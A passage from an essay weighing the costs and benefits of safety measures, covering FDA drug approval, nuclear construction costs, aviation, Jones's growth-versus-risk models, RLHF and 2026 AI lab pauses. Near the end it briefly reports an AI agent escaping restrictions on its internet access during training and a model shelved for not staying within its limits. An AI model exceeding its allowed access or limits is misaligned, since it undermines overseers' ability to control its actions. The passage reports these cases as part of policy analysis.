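The number of new drugs a year had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, so Peltzman had to estimate how many would have appeared without the law. He built a simple model in which companies develop more drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors are growing, and fewer when they have recently introduced many. He fitted the model to the years before the law. It accounted for the earlier fall and predicted about 41 new drugs a year afterwards. Peltzman blamed the law for the whole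 gap between this prediction and the actual number, about 25 drugs a year. The model uses only 15 years of data, but a comparison with Britain supports his conclusion. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

A fall in the number of new drugs is a loss only if some of the missing drugs would have been useful. Peltzman estimated that patients lost much more by missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases. His calculation left out drug safety. Counting new drugs also leaves out what companies learned from the trials they now had to run, which the AI Now Institute saw as the main benefit of drug approval.

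Later evidence on faster drug reviews is mixed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. But the result depends heavily on the number of deaths attributed to Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. With a higher estimate of those deaths, the faster reviews produced a net loss of between $1 billion and $201 billion.

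Delay can also push people towards untested substitutes. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the paper Tabarrok was discussing, Mulligan (2021) finds enormous benefits from the rapid approval of Covid vaccines. While people waited for vaccines, governments closed schools and hospitals cancelled appointments, and no agency demanded a randomized trial of either. Something similar could happen in AI if customers waiting for a carefully tested model switch to one with weaker safeguards.

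So is the FDA too strict? Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, answer that it depends on the disease. Trials usually have a pass mark that gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of approval. A more lenient pass mark lets through more useless drugs, but rejects fewer good ones. To compare the two mistakes, they score harm from 0 (none) to 1 (death). The side effects of a useless drug score 0.07. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, so rejecting a good drug for it harms each patient about ten times as much as approving a useless one. Prostate cancer scores about 0.05, so there the two mistakes are almost equally bad. They then calculate the pass mark and the size of trial that would do the least harm overall:

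| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found that the usual 2.5% limit on the chance of an ineffective drug passing its trial was too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases they examined and too lenient for the other five. The published version of their paper, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), gives optimal limits of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

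These figures assume that half of the drugs in such trials work. If 60% did, the best pass mark for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. The FDA says only 25% to 30% of drugs get through phase 3, so the right pass marks are probably much stricter than the ones in the table. Even so, a single standard can cause deaths both by being too strict for some drugs and by being too lenient for others. Unlike the worst risks from AI, the side effects in this calculation are of a known and limited size, and they fall on the patients who hope to benefit.

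### Why nuclear plants became expensive

Nuclear power is the favourite example of people who think safety rules can kill a technology. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a technology shouldn't be used until it is shown to be safe, for the failure to build more nuclear power, which he thinks may be the worst mistake society has made in his lifetime. Crawford fears that AI "could end up like nuclear, where nothing gets approved". Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing coal and gas, so plants that were never built would presumably have prevented more.

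American nuclear plants did become slower and more expensive to build. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, says the best-documented cause is new safety requirements for plants already under construction, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to figures that AEI, a think tank, published with the essay, plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s, 150 to 200 months was routine. Costs rose much less in France. In China they reportedly fell from about $5,180 per kilowatt for a plant begun in 1987 to about $1,300 for recent ones. So rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power.

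People disagree about how much of the increase in American nuclear construction costs came from regulation. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that later plants of a design cost more than the first, although experience should have made them cheaper. According to IFP, a think tank that favours faster innovation, the study attributes 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1988 to indirect costs, such as engineers and managers, and IFP blames regulation for much of that. Van Doren, in *Nuclear Power*, emphasises the study's finding that construction crews became less productive. Both could be right, because crews work slowly when regulation keeps changing the plans. The Cato Institute, which is usually quick to blame regulation, attributes the high costs of recent projects in the United States, France and Finland to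 a mixture of regulation, design choices and mismanagement.

Even the basic figures on nuclear construction costs are disputed. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the main international comparison leaves out interest and uses selective data. Interest makes a large difference when construction is slow. If a company borrows at 8% and spends $5 billion evenly over the construction period, the plant costs about $6.1 billion if it takes five years to build and $9.4 billion if it takes fifteen. A safety rule that only caused delay could therefore be very expensive, even if it didn't change the plant's design. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* describes a debate among progressives in which supporters of nuclear power deny that regulation raised its cost much, and opponents insist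 that it did.

The record partly supports Crawford's fear. Safety rules probably did a lot to hold back nuclear power, and replacing it with coal killed people. But much of the damage seems to have come from changing the rules after construction had begun. A strict rule announced in advance would have been cheaper to follow. Dean Ball made a similar complaint about AI in 2026, when companies found out what the government required only after they had built their models.

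### Aviation grew while it became safer

According to World Bank figures, airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Barnett and Reig Torra calculate that the risk of dying on a flight fell 39-fold over roughly the same period. If the risk had stayed at its 1970s level, about 13,000 passengers would have died in 2019, and it is hard to believe that so many people would still have flown.

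Some improvements made flying both safer and cheaper. From 1953 an American rule kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, in case an engine failed. By 1985 jet engines had become so reliable that the FAA began to relax the rule as the evidence came in. Airlines could then cross the Atlantic with two engines instead of three or four, which made long flights cheaper.

Poor safety can also end a line of business. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

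The growth of air travel under strict safety rules shows that such rules don't have to stop an industry from growing. It doesn't prove that safety work caused the growth, since cheaper fares and rising incomes explain much of it. Aviation also had an advantage that AI lacks. An airline's customers are the people who die in its crashes, so they are willing to pay for safety.

### Why richer people buy more safety

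The Stanford economist Charles Jones has a theory of when progress should turn towards safety. In *Life and Growth* (2016) he points out that extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, while an extra year of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. A third car adds little, but a year in which to enjoy two cars is still worth having. He writes the value of a year with consumption c as

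u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here ū reflects the value of being alive at all, and γ determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1 (where the formula uses a logarithm), and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

Suppose a person values a year of life at six times her yearly consumption. If γ is 2 and her consumption doubles, the formula gives a value of thirteen times her new consumption. She would then pay more than four times as much for the same reduction in risk, although she is only twice as rich. Jones shows that if γ is high enough, a society should put a growing share of its money and research into saving lives, even though this slows the growth of ordinary consumption. If γ is low, it should keep putting consumption first.

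American health spending has risen from about 5% of national income in 1960 to nearly 18%, which fits the theory, though high prices are part of the reason. The theory also explains Crawford's trend better than changing attitudes do. People may demand more testing than their grandparents did because they can afford it and have more to lose.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones applied the same formula to AI. Imagine that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. Another year adds 10% to consumption and puts 1% of everything at risk, so people should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If it is worth six times at the start, the answer depends almost entirely on γ:

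| γ | Years before stopping | Consumption, compared with the start | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 98% |

"The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" models an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. How long people should use it depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, they should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, they should stop within five years. The 1% is an assumption that nobody has measured, and if the risk were 2% a year, people shouldn't use the AI at all.

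In the model, safety research can also serve progress. If researchers halve the yearly risk to 0.5% and γ is 2, people should use AI for 11 years instead of 4.5 and end up three times as rich as at the start. Their total chance of survival would hardly change, at about 95%, because they would use the safer technology for longer. They would take almost all the benefit of the safety research as additional progress, which is another case of risk compensation, but a sensible one here.

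Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also makes them live longer, since AI could then save lives as well as end them. Andreessen makes this argument, and it is a serious one. But it requires an estimate of both how many lives AI would save and how many it might end, and Andreessen counts only the lives saved. Jones's model also assumes a single decision-maker who can stop whenever the risk gets too high, which doesn't describe several companies in a race.

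### Safety research that made chatbots useful

The best example of safety research that improved an AI product is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or training a model on people's judgements of its answers. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give an AI system a goal that nobody could write down exactly. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. They trained a model to predict these choices and used its scores to train the robot. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

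In 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT, a group of language models trained with this method. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI used both to train the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, the largest version made things up about half as often as GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. Scores on some standard tests fell, which OpenAI called an "alignment tax", but it reduced the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the extra training.

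ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in a similar way, came out in November 2022 and started a commercial race. Some people who worry about AI regard human feedback as a mistake because it turned an awkward research tool into a product that attracted enormous investment. Christiano replied in 2023 that somebody would soon have found a similar method anyway, and that holding it back would mostly have made the later jump more sudden. His claim can't be tested. But if companies would have developed the method anyway to improve their products, safety researchers only made it arrive a little sooner, and they deserve less credit for it as well as less blame.

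It can also be hard to tell whether safety has improved or models have just become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each model's scores on ordinary ability tests into one number and found that scores on many safety tests followed it very closely. A test of truthfulness, for example, partly measured how much a model knew. A company could therefore build a bigger model and present its better score as progress in safety. More capable models did worse on other safety tests, such as those on knowledge useful for making weapons.

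A more knowledgeable model that gives fewer wrong answers about medicine is safer for its users, but companies will make that kind of improvement without encouragement. Crawford's claim is therefore most obviously true of the safety work that least needs advocates.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In 2026 AI companies also took precautions that didn't improve their products in the short run. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training for its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had also shelved the planned October release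 of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The evaluations were a safety measure, so this precaution delayed other safety work.

None of these announcements quantifies the losses from the delay. Two weeks is about 8% of a six-month lead over competitors, a serious loss for a company but a small one for the public. Customers who were expecting GPT-6.1 in October got GPT-6.2 in November. The delay was a small loss by comparison if the few weeks of extra work prevented another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did.

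Sam Altman didn't pretend that safety was free. In remarks that Boston 25 News carried, he said that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs" and that slower progress would be well worth them. Jensen Huang said in the same debate that innovation and safety aren't mutually exclusive and that "you can definitely have both at the same time". These statements sound contradictory, but the two men were probably thinking of different measures:

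| Effect of the measure | Older example | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| It improves the product | Reliable jet engines | Training on human feedback |
| It costs time or money | Clinical trials | Safety cases and monitoring |
| It stops a line of work, at least for a while | Grounding the Comet | Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra |

Huang is right about measures that improve the product. He said a company should take its time until it has something the market would appreciate, and customers do appreciate a reliable model. Altman was talking about work that customers mostly don't notice. Andreessen's sentence about murder is an objection to slowing or stopping AI, and it hardly applies to human feedback, which gave people useful chatbots sooner. But he also lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the enemy's ideas, as if every safety measure were a way of stopping something. Crawford's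 seat belt comparison could lead readers to the opposite mistake of thinking that safety is always a cheap improvement to something people will use anyway.

A safety measure's effect on progress can change over time. Clinical trials take drug companies years, but doctors now trust new drugs largely because of them. Monitoring an agent is an expense for OpenAI today, but a bank might refuse to use an agent without it. In both cases, someone had to pay for the measure before customers wanted it.

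Crawford accepts that stopping some work can be right. In *Draft for comment* he says a ban on research should be either narrow, such as one on experiments to make germs more dangerous, or temporary, until researchers have worked out safety procedures. His model for a temporary ban is genetic engineering in the 1970s, when scientists voluntarily paused certain experiments and agreed on precautions at the 1975 Asilomar conference. OpenAI's pauses fit the description of a temporary ban fairly well, since the company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

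Amodei's proposal to limit the pace of frontier AI doesn't fit Crawford's view that the path to safety does not lie in "a general, across-the-board slowdown of progress", because each danger needs its own remedy. Crawford's rule is a good one when engineers know what the dangers are. Amodei wants more time partly because researchers don't yet understand the newest models well enough to know which remedies they need. So someone can agree with Crawford that safety is part of progress and still disagree with him about whether to slow down.
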